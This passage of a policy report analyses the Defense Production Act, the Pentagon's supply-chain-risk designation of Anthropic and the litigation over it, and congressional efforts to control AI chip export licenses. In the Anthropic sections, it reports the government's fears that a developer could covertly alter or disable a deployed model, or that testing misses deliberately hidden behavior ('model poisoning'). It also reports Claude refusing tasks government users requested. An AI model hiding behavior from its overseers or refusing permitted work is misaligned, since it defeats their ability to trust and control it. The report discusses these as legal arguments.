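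The DPA did not lapse again on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed an extension on August 8 and the House on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The administration was still using the law on October 8, when the Energy Department made its refinery announcement.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a Breaking Defense report, said on November 25 that Congress still needed to pass either full-year spending bills or another stopgap by December 11, when the current authority ends. Congress does not appear to have passed a longer DPA extension by December 5.

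So far Congress has made little use of the leverage these deadlines give it. Its September extension came six months after the ultimatum to Anthropic but did not limit the use of Title I on AI companies. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) lists it with extensions for grain inspection, food aid and passport fees. Members who objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would have had to hold up funding for the whole government or let a law that also speeds up missile production expire.

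### How H.R. 7688 would change Title I

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would renew the law until September 30, 2031, and narrow Title I somewhat. Under current law, the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise cause serious hardship in that market. The bill would also require an emergency or natural disaster.

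The committee's version, as the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor prints it, would also limit such control to one year. The President could extend it for up to 180 days by personally reporting to Congress that defense needs require it. If a President rationed AI chips among cloud providers and frontier labs, the rationing could last about 18 months at most. But the text does not clearly prevent a President from making new findings and starting again.

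The emergency requirement may apply only to the subsection of Title I on the civilian market. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), a version of the bill offered as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, adds the requirement only to that subsection, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition on the use of Title I in general. If so, the Pentagon would not need an emergency to order Anthropic to supply Claude.

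A smaller edit that could matter more to Anthropic deletes the words "or appropriate" from the main grant of power, so a President could issue only orders that are "necessary" for national defense. Anthropic could then argue that the Pentagon doesn't need Claude when xAI will sell it a similar model on the terms it wants. But the President would still decide what is necessary, and judges would probably defer.

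Other parts of the bill could help the government. They would raise the maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agency heads "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies. The bill does not define "relevant", so the Pentagon might claim it can waive the rule that lets a company refuse an order for a product it doesn't sell.

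The bill's rules on private gain are stricter. It would bar Title III money from going to any company in which the President, the Vice President, certain senior officials or their close relatives hold at least 20 percent of a class of shares. This would be a real change because the criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to the President. The restriction would not stop a President from favoring projects that help their party, or from using Title I against a company that had criticized the government.

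The bill would move Title III decisions from the President to other officials. The budget director would run the committee that oversees the DPA, and the Treasury Secretary would manage its fund. The President can fire both, so the change would probably improve record-keeping more than independence. The bill would also repeal the President's power to waive the limits on Title III spending. In exchange, it would double the $50 million threshold and require only a notice to Congress, rather than an act of Congress, for spending above it.

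Representative Warren Davidson's June amendment gave the bill another possible route to passage after its approval in committee. It does not appear to have become law by either route as of early December. If H.R. 7688 passes with its five-year renewal, Congress will give up the frequent deadlines that now let it demand further changes.

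## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the lawsuits over it

After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk" instead of carrying out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. He did so under laws that Congress wrote mainly to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts. A trial judge in San Francisco found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a second statute.

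### From the deadline to the designation

Anthropic announced its refusal on February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces in full the posts that followed. In a post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

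A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped any cloud provider with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to the company.

Agencies complied quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

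Officials wrote the justification afterwards. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

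OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Those terms sound close to the two limits Anthropic had insisted on, but Altman also said existing law and policy already reflected them, so they may have restricted the Pentagon very little. In an internal memo that reached the press in early March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater".

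### Two procurement laws

Hegseth relied on two similarly worded statutes. Both allow the government to exclude a supplier of information technology, but they differ on several points that later mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defense authorization act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Defense Secretary | The head of an agency |
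| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation of technology products |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none, but Congress must get an explanation | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
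| Court review | A district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Congress passed the older law because it feared that global supply chains would let attackers plant counterfeit parts or malicious code in military networks. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic is an American company, and the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

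Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. The Justice Department conceded this in court and described a much narrower designation, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers or other agencies. Under the section 3252 designation, they could even use it as a general tool to write software for a military system. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a corrupted model could put flaws into the software it writes.

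The Pentagon had ordinary ways to stop using Claude. It could have ended its agreements with Anthropic or begun debarment proceedings, which can bar a company from federal contracts after notice and a chance to respond. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the department instead chose a rarely used statute.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

A buyer can normally choose its suppliers, and the Supreme Court has given the government wide freedom to do so since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). The government argued that this freedom matters most in war, when a vendor's objection could disrupt an operation.

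According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He said that later, during an active military operation, an Anthropic executive talked with a Pentagon software vendor and questioned the use of Claude. Michael concluded that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto".

He also argued that the military can't fully inspect a model, and that a company that trains its moral views into its products might change the next version without telling anyone, whatever the contract allowed. The government added that ending the Pentagon's direct agreement with Anthropic would not fix this, because other contractors supplied products that included Claude.

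Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with an operation because, once it delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what users typed. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version before putting it into service. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that it stated openly and had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about, and he had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

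The government was entitled to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic did not dispute that. The fear of tampering is a weaker argument, but it has some basis because testing can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. However, the same fear applies to every AI company whose models the Pentagon can't fully inspect. The evidence that Anthropic in particular might tamper was mostly that it had argued with the government.

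### The California case

Anthropic filed both suits on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's contractor ban and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On August 27, Lin decided nearly all of the case in Anthropic's favor.

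A company claiming retaliation for speech has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. In Anthropic's case, the government argued that the dispute was about a contract and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private.

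Lin disagreed because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute reached the press, and he imposed it after Amodei publicly refused. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

Courts usually give the government more leeway to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, weighing its practical needs against the employee's or supplier's right to speak. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a customer doesn't order other companies to boycott a supplier. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did apply.

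Due process protects a company's reputation only if the government also takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work, so Lin held that the government should have given it notice and a chance to respond first. In her view, this would have made a difference, because the main danger cited in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and the company could easily have explained that it lacked the access to do so.

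**Excess of statutory power.** The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority for the contractor ban, although its lawyers had refused in March to agree to an order against the ban. Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, because Congress was concerned with covert acts by adversaries, not with a vendor that openly insists on certain terms.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary in charge of intelligence, but Michael, whose office handles research and engineering, wrote this one. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees didn't discuss any.

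**Arbitrary decision-making.** The government changed its explanation during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off, possibly during an operation. A week later he wrote only about future updates, and by the summer the government was calling the threat "model poisoning". Lin concluded that officials had assembled reasons for a decision Hegseth had already announced.

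Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order was *ultra vires* because no statute or constitutional power let him ban a company from all federal business. Lin rejected it because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

### The D.C. Circuit case

In Washington, Anthropic challenged only the exclusion under section 4713. It asked for an emergency stay on March 11, and three judges refused on April 8. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that they weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

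At the argument on May 19, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, so Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

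The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government two to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, who also wrote the Changji Esquel decision, said the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

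Katsas rejected both constitutional claims. He found that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then a fair opportunity to contest them. On the speech claim, he held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more AI regulation. Henderson dissented.

### Why the courts disagreed

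The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic might be an "adversary" that would "subvert" a military system, which is hard to say of a supplier with a security clearance. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" the function or use of a product, which more closely describes a company that trains its model to refuse tasks.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" is still hard to justify. The word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges usually interpret a general word in such a list in light of the specific ones. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat. A buyer that knows about a product's restrictions, tests it and approves it has not obviously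 suffered any manipulation.

The courts also described the same events differently. One refusal the government relied on involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She treated the question about the overseas operation as a single remark that led to no action. Katsas considered such incidents reasonable grounds for doubt and did not require proof that Anthropic intended any harm.

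The scope of each case also mattered. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which went far beyond what a worried buyer would need. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, and it is easier to believe that a refused contract term was the real reason for that narrower decision.

The two decisions are harder to reconcile on due process. Section 4713 lets the government delay notice for urgent security reasons, but Anthropic pointed out in its request for a stay that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Five weeks before the September ruling, the D.C. Circuit had also ruled partly for Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.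 It held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. Lin relied on that decision and saw no good reason to give Anthropic less protection.

### Where the designation stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed pro-government rulings.

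Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's decision can't change that, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under section 4713. Her ruling protects Anthropic's other business because it covers the contractor ban and the President's order. Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude again, though they don't have to.

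Other suppliers have reason to worry about the September ruling, because any agency head can use section 4713 and many technology products come with limits on their use. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what now counts as a risk.

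### The cost of waiting

Anthropic won its first court relief 27 days after the posts, which is fast for a lawsuit against the government. By then, more than a hundred business customers had told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

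The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. The growth does suggest that a quick court order can prevent most of the damage for a company with many private customers. A smaller firm that sold mainly to the military might not have survived until the final ruling. Even Anthropic never got relief from the section 4713 exclusion, and the Pentagon's 180-day period for removing its products would have run out in early September, before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

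Some officials continued to seek Anthropic's help. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using it. Lin saw this as further evidence that nobody really believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

### Public statements as evidence of motive

Lin treated the posts by Trump and Hegseth as direct evidence of retaliation. The posts attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" and announced the punishment before anyone had made the required findings. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

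Such evidence is strongest when the hostile words are part of the decision itself. Lin distinguished an earlier 2026 case about federal employee unions, in which an appeals court upheld an order by Trump. The order contained no retaliatory language, and the court did not think hostile remarks in accompanying talking points were enough to show retaliation. A more careful administration could therefore weaken a retaliation claim by issuing a plain order with a security rationale and saying nothing online.

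The D.C. Circuit's decision also shows how a second reason can defeat a retaliation claim. Anthropic had criticized the government and refused a contract term in the same week, so a court could attribute the exclusion to either. By this report's test, the contractor ban and the order to all agencies were self-serving, because they punished a critic and served no security purpose that the government could explain. The Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own systems was less clearly self-serving, because a department that wanted unrestricted use had a real reason to choose another supplier.

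### Compared with a refused export license

Anthropic had several advantages that a company seeking an export license would lack. The Administrative Procedure Act applied to the section 3252 designation, so the government had to show the court its records, which contained little beyond the four-page memorandum. The Export Control Reform Act exempts license decisions from that kind of review. An exporter's main statutory claim would be that the government acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal authority. The judge in Anthropic's case rejected that claim outright, though she agreed with the company on almost everything else.

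An American exporter could still sue for retaliation, but it would probably have a weaker case. BIS can restrict a single company by private letter, without a public post or having to explain itself to Congress. Refusing a license is also a narrow act within the agency's usual powers, so it looks more like the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld than the boycott Lin struck down.

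## Congress's attempts to control chip licenses

The Commerce Department does not publish its decisions on chip licenses, so members of Congress often learn about an approval from the press or from Nvidia. Members have tried to get more information and to limit which chips officials may approve for China. On November 19, 2026, a House committee chairman published license records showing that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. Two weeks later, congressional leaders were ready to add three chip bills to the yearly defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the President the most. It would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for weaker chips.

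### Who can see a license file

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires Commerce to keep license applications and decisions from the public, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Companies have good reasons to want this secrecy, because an application can reveal their customers and technical plans to competitors. But it also means outsiders usually can't tell whether officials approved a sale to a company with military ties.

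License files are generally confidential, but Commerce must give them to a congressional committee that oversees export controls if its chair or senior minority member asks. The main committees are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. The minority member's right is unusual because most congressional investigations need the majority's support. The committee may not publish confidential files unless the full committee decides that keeping them secret is against the national interest.

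In December 2025, the month President Trump announced the H200 sales, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the two committees, asked Commerce for information about its review of licenses for the chip. The public did not see detailed license records until almost a year later.

ECRA sets no deadline for answering such a request and no penalty for ignoring one. It is unclear whether members could sue. An older law gives small groups of committee members a right to information, and in 2020 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let House Democrats sue under that law for records about the lease of Trump's Washington hotel. In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, but the members dropped their case and the Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

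A 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to send Congress a yearly report on license applications involving certain restricted companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The report mainly covers companies already on Commerce's restricted lists, so it would leave out many large buyers of AI chips.

### The files that Mast released

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, published license information about Nvidia and AMD on November 19, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also said Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to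 help with its sales.

The approvals for Alibaba and Tencent may have been legal, because the Pentagon's list mainly restricts what the Pentagon can buy and doesn't automatically block an export license. But BIS's H200 rule excludes military users, so officials should have to explain why they considered these two companies safe.

Many of the 879,000 approved chips had probably not reached data centers in mainland China. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth about $26 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. The comparison is rough because the records also cover AMD chips and may include cheaper models.

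Mast's announcement cites his authority as chairman and does not mention a committee vote. If the committee did not vote, Nvidia or AMD could argue that Mast broke ECRA's confidentiality rule, but they would have trouble doing much about it. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their work in hearings and committee reports. The Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that this protection does not extend to press releases, but a chip maker trying to calm an angry Congress has little reason to sue a chairman.

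The release came ten months after BIS issued its H200 rule and two days after Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. Mast already knew something about the scale of the requests in January, when he said that companies were "requesting to sell millions of advanced AI chips", as quoted in w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). ECRA therefore gave a committee chairman access to the facts, but nothing required him to share them while the sales were still going on.

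Congress could fix this by requiring BIS to publish every three months the number of chips it approves for each country, without naming customers. Nvidia already gives investors some figures on its China sales, so publishing totals would reveal few commercial secrets.

### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

Mast published the files a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had admitted to an affair, and news reports said it was with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia. American authorities suspected her of spying for China and suspected Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denied she was a spy, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

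None of this proved that China had influenced American chip policy. Senate Republican leader John Thune supported an investigation but said it would be wrong to make assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump, as Mollenkamp reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026). But Huang had been the best-known opponent of export controls and had traveled to China with Trump in May. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to know what the administration had known about the relationship.

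Reuters reported that a growing number of lawmakers also criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department for its oversight of Nvidia, and the administration for refusing to put dozens of Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular buyers. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Lutnick to testify on December 10. The news site Paktechstan reported, alongside Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), that the committee later voted to subpoena Lutnick if he skips a hearing on December 17.

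Congress has trouble enforcing a subpoena against a cabinet member. If Lutnick ignored one, the Senate could hold him in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. The Justice Department, which like Lutnick answers to the President, would then decide whether to bring charges. The Senate can ask a court to enforce some of its subpoenas, but the law that allows this excludes executive officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

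The vote still put political pressure on Lutnick because Republicans control the committee. Two people told Reuters that White House officials were already discussing in November whether to push him out. When Democrats take over the committee in January 2027, they will have the votes to issue subpoenas and release files without Republican help.

### From GAIN AI to AI OVERWATCH

Congress had come close to limiting chip sales a year earlier. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the act with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana who sponsored the act, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists"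 to defeat it.

BIS then adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 rule, which requires an exporter to certify that an H200 sale to China won't delay American orders. But BIS can drop that condition as quickly as it created it. If Congress had passed the GAIN AI Act, an administration would have needed a new law to remove the requirement.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the bill as a call for oversight like that for arms sales. Mast's committee approved it in January. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a Senate version in April. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Banks announced in July that the act was in the Senate's defense bill. Chow's *Beijing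 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that two related bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, were also moving into the defense bill.

The defense bill then stalled on July 14, when only 50 senators voted to take it up, ten short of the number needed to end debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Lobbying the administration had worked against GAIN AI. In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying it to remove or weaken the defense bill's chip provisions, as Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

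The allegations about Huang made it less likely to work again. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" about limiting China's access to advanced chips. On December 3, Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the three bills. The security arguments for the bills had hardly changed since July, but siding with Nvidia had become much more awkward for Republicans.

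### What AI OVERWATCH would do

Congress has considered several versions of the bill, and they differ in ways that affect how well it would restrain a President.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 | Terms reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips banned outright | None, apart from a temporary freeze | The most powerful chips and most new data center chips | The same as in the Senate bill | Blackwell-class chips, for at least 18 months |
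| Notice to Congress for other advanced chips | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days |
| How Congress could block a license | Joint resolution, with fast-track rules | No special procedure | Joint resolution, without fast-track rules | A 30-day window to block it |
| Presidential waiver | None | None | None | None reported |

The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered in June. Negotiators have since changed some terms, and the enacted wording may differ further.

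#### The banned chips

The June amendment requires BIS to deny every license for a "restricted" chip going to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The State Department could add other countries under an American arms embargo. The ban would also apply to a company in Malaysia, for example, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries.

A data center chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's main measure of computing power, is 21,000 or more. A second test covers smaller chips with high performance per square millimeter. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, would not be restricted, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips for data centers would be.

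BIS uses the same figure of 21,000 in its January rule, so this part of the ban would change little about what Chinese companies can buy today, but it would stop an administration from suddenly changing the policy. Such a change was a real possibility, since Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow a less powerful version of Blackwell.

The amendment sets a stricter limit for chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. BIS would have to deny a license for these chips once their TPP reaches 4,800, or a lower figure if they are especially dense. If Nvidia cut a new Blackwell chip down to a TPP of 15,000 for Chinese customers, BIS would have to refuse a license, even though the slightly faster H200 would still be eligible. Nvidia could therefore repeat its H20 strategy only by designing a chip for the lower threshold.

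#### Licenses that go to Congress

BIS would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving a license for any other advanced data center chip. The limits on processing power and memory speed are low enough to cover the H20 as well as the H200. BIS could not avoid the requirement by issuing one general license for many sales.

The notice would include the application, the proposed license, the number of chips and the name of the buyer. BIS would also have to certify that the sale won't:

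- support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly;
- reduce the supply of chips for American buyers;
- erode the American lead in total computing power;
- harm national security.

The military certification could matter more than the 30-day wait. BIS would have to certify that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer has supported or will support Chinese military or intelligence work. Officials would find it hard to certify this for Alibaba or Tencent while the Pentagon lists them as military companies.

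Courts would probably not check whether a certification was true, because the amendment would put the new section into ECRA, which exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review. Members of Congress would have to find any errors themselves, though they would have BIS's supporting analysis.

#### The freeze on existing sales

The amendment would cancel every existing license for these chips in the listed countries. BIS would then have to reject new applications within one business day. This requirement would end two weeks after Commerce gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China.

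The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would largely decide how long the freeze lasted. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to resume H200 sales could submit a short strategy within days, while one who opposed them could take years.

#### Could the President waive the ban?

Neither the June amendment nor the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lets the President waive the ban, even in an emergency. But both let BIS change the definition of restricted chips starting 24 months after Commerce submits its strategy. BIS would need a majority vote of officials from several departments and would have to consult Congress at least 30 days before the change took effect.

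The President can fire those officials, so the vote would not be a strong safeguard. The delay would be more useful, because an administration that had to wait two years to loosen the ban couldn't offer Blackwell chips in next month's trade talks. The terms reported in December guarantee a shorter ban, of at least 18 months.

### How the 30-day window compares with arms sales

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would apply "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales" to AI chips. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President must notify Congress before approving a large arms sale, usually 30 days in advance. Congress can then block the sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. The President can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

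Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Its best-known recent attempt came in 2019, after the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran to approve 22 arms deals, worth about $8 billion, for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without waiting for congressional review. The Senate voted to block all 22, and the House agreed on three. Trump vetoed those three resolutions in July, and none of the Senate's override attempts got more than 46 votes.

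The review has had some effect through bargaining. In 1986 both houses passed a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Ronald Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate upheld the veto by a single vote, but only after he removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The State Department also traditionally shows planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, and it has often waited when one of them objected. That custom isn't binding, and administrations have sometimes ignored it.

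AI OVERWATCH would be stronger than the arms-sale law because the published versions have no emergency exception like the one Trump used in 2019. Its review would also apply to every license, while the arms-sale law covers only sales above certain values.

The June amendment is weaker in other respects. Mast's original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), borrowed the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales. This procedure lets supporters force a resolution out of committee after a set number of days, and it limits debate so that opponents can't filibuster. The amendment omits it, so a Senate leader who supported the sale could refuse to schedule a vote, and the resolution's supporters would normally need 60 votes to end debate.

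The schedule would be difficult to meet even if congressional leaders cooperated. Congress has to *enact* the resolution within 30 days, including the time for the President's decision and any veto override. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Both houses would therefore have to pass the resolution by about day 18 to be sure of having time to override a veto by day 30.

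Congress would get longer notice of a license that arrives between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away, because BIS would have to wait 60 days before approving it. But the amendment doesn't extend the 30-day limit for the joint resolution to match, which looks like a drafting mistake. The mistake may not matter much, because a joint resolution that passes on day 45 is still a law and could stop any chips that the company hasn't shipped.

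Chips usually ship much faster than weapons. A fighter jet can take years to build and deliver, which gives Congress time to change its mind after the review ends. Nvidia could ship H200s from a warehouse within days of getting a license.

The 30-day window would therefore probably not stop a President determined to approve a sale. But members of both parties would learn of the sale before it happened, which ECRA does not now guarantee. If the window had existed in 2026, Congress would have known about the planned licenses for Alibaba and Tencent before Nvidia could ship the chips.

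### How a flat ban could fail: the TikTok law

A flat ban would require only one new law, rather than a winning vote in Congress each time. A President who wanted to lift the ban would have to persuade Congress to act. The main danger is that the President might not enforce it, as happened with a law about TikTok.

Congress passed that law in April 2024 by large bipartisan majorities. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok running would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so a company could in theory have owed $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

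The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that the parties had signed binding agreements. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, without making that certification. His later orders delayed enforcement until January 2026, when a joint venture with American investors took over most of TikTok's American business.

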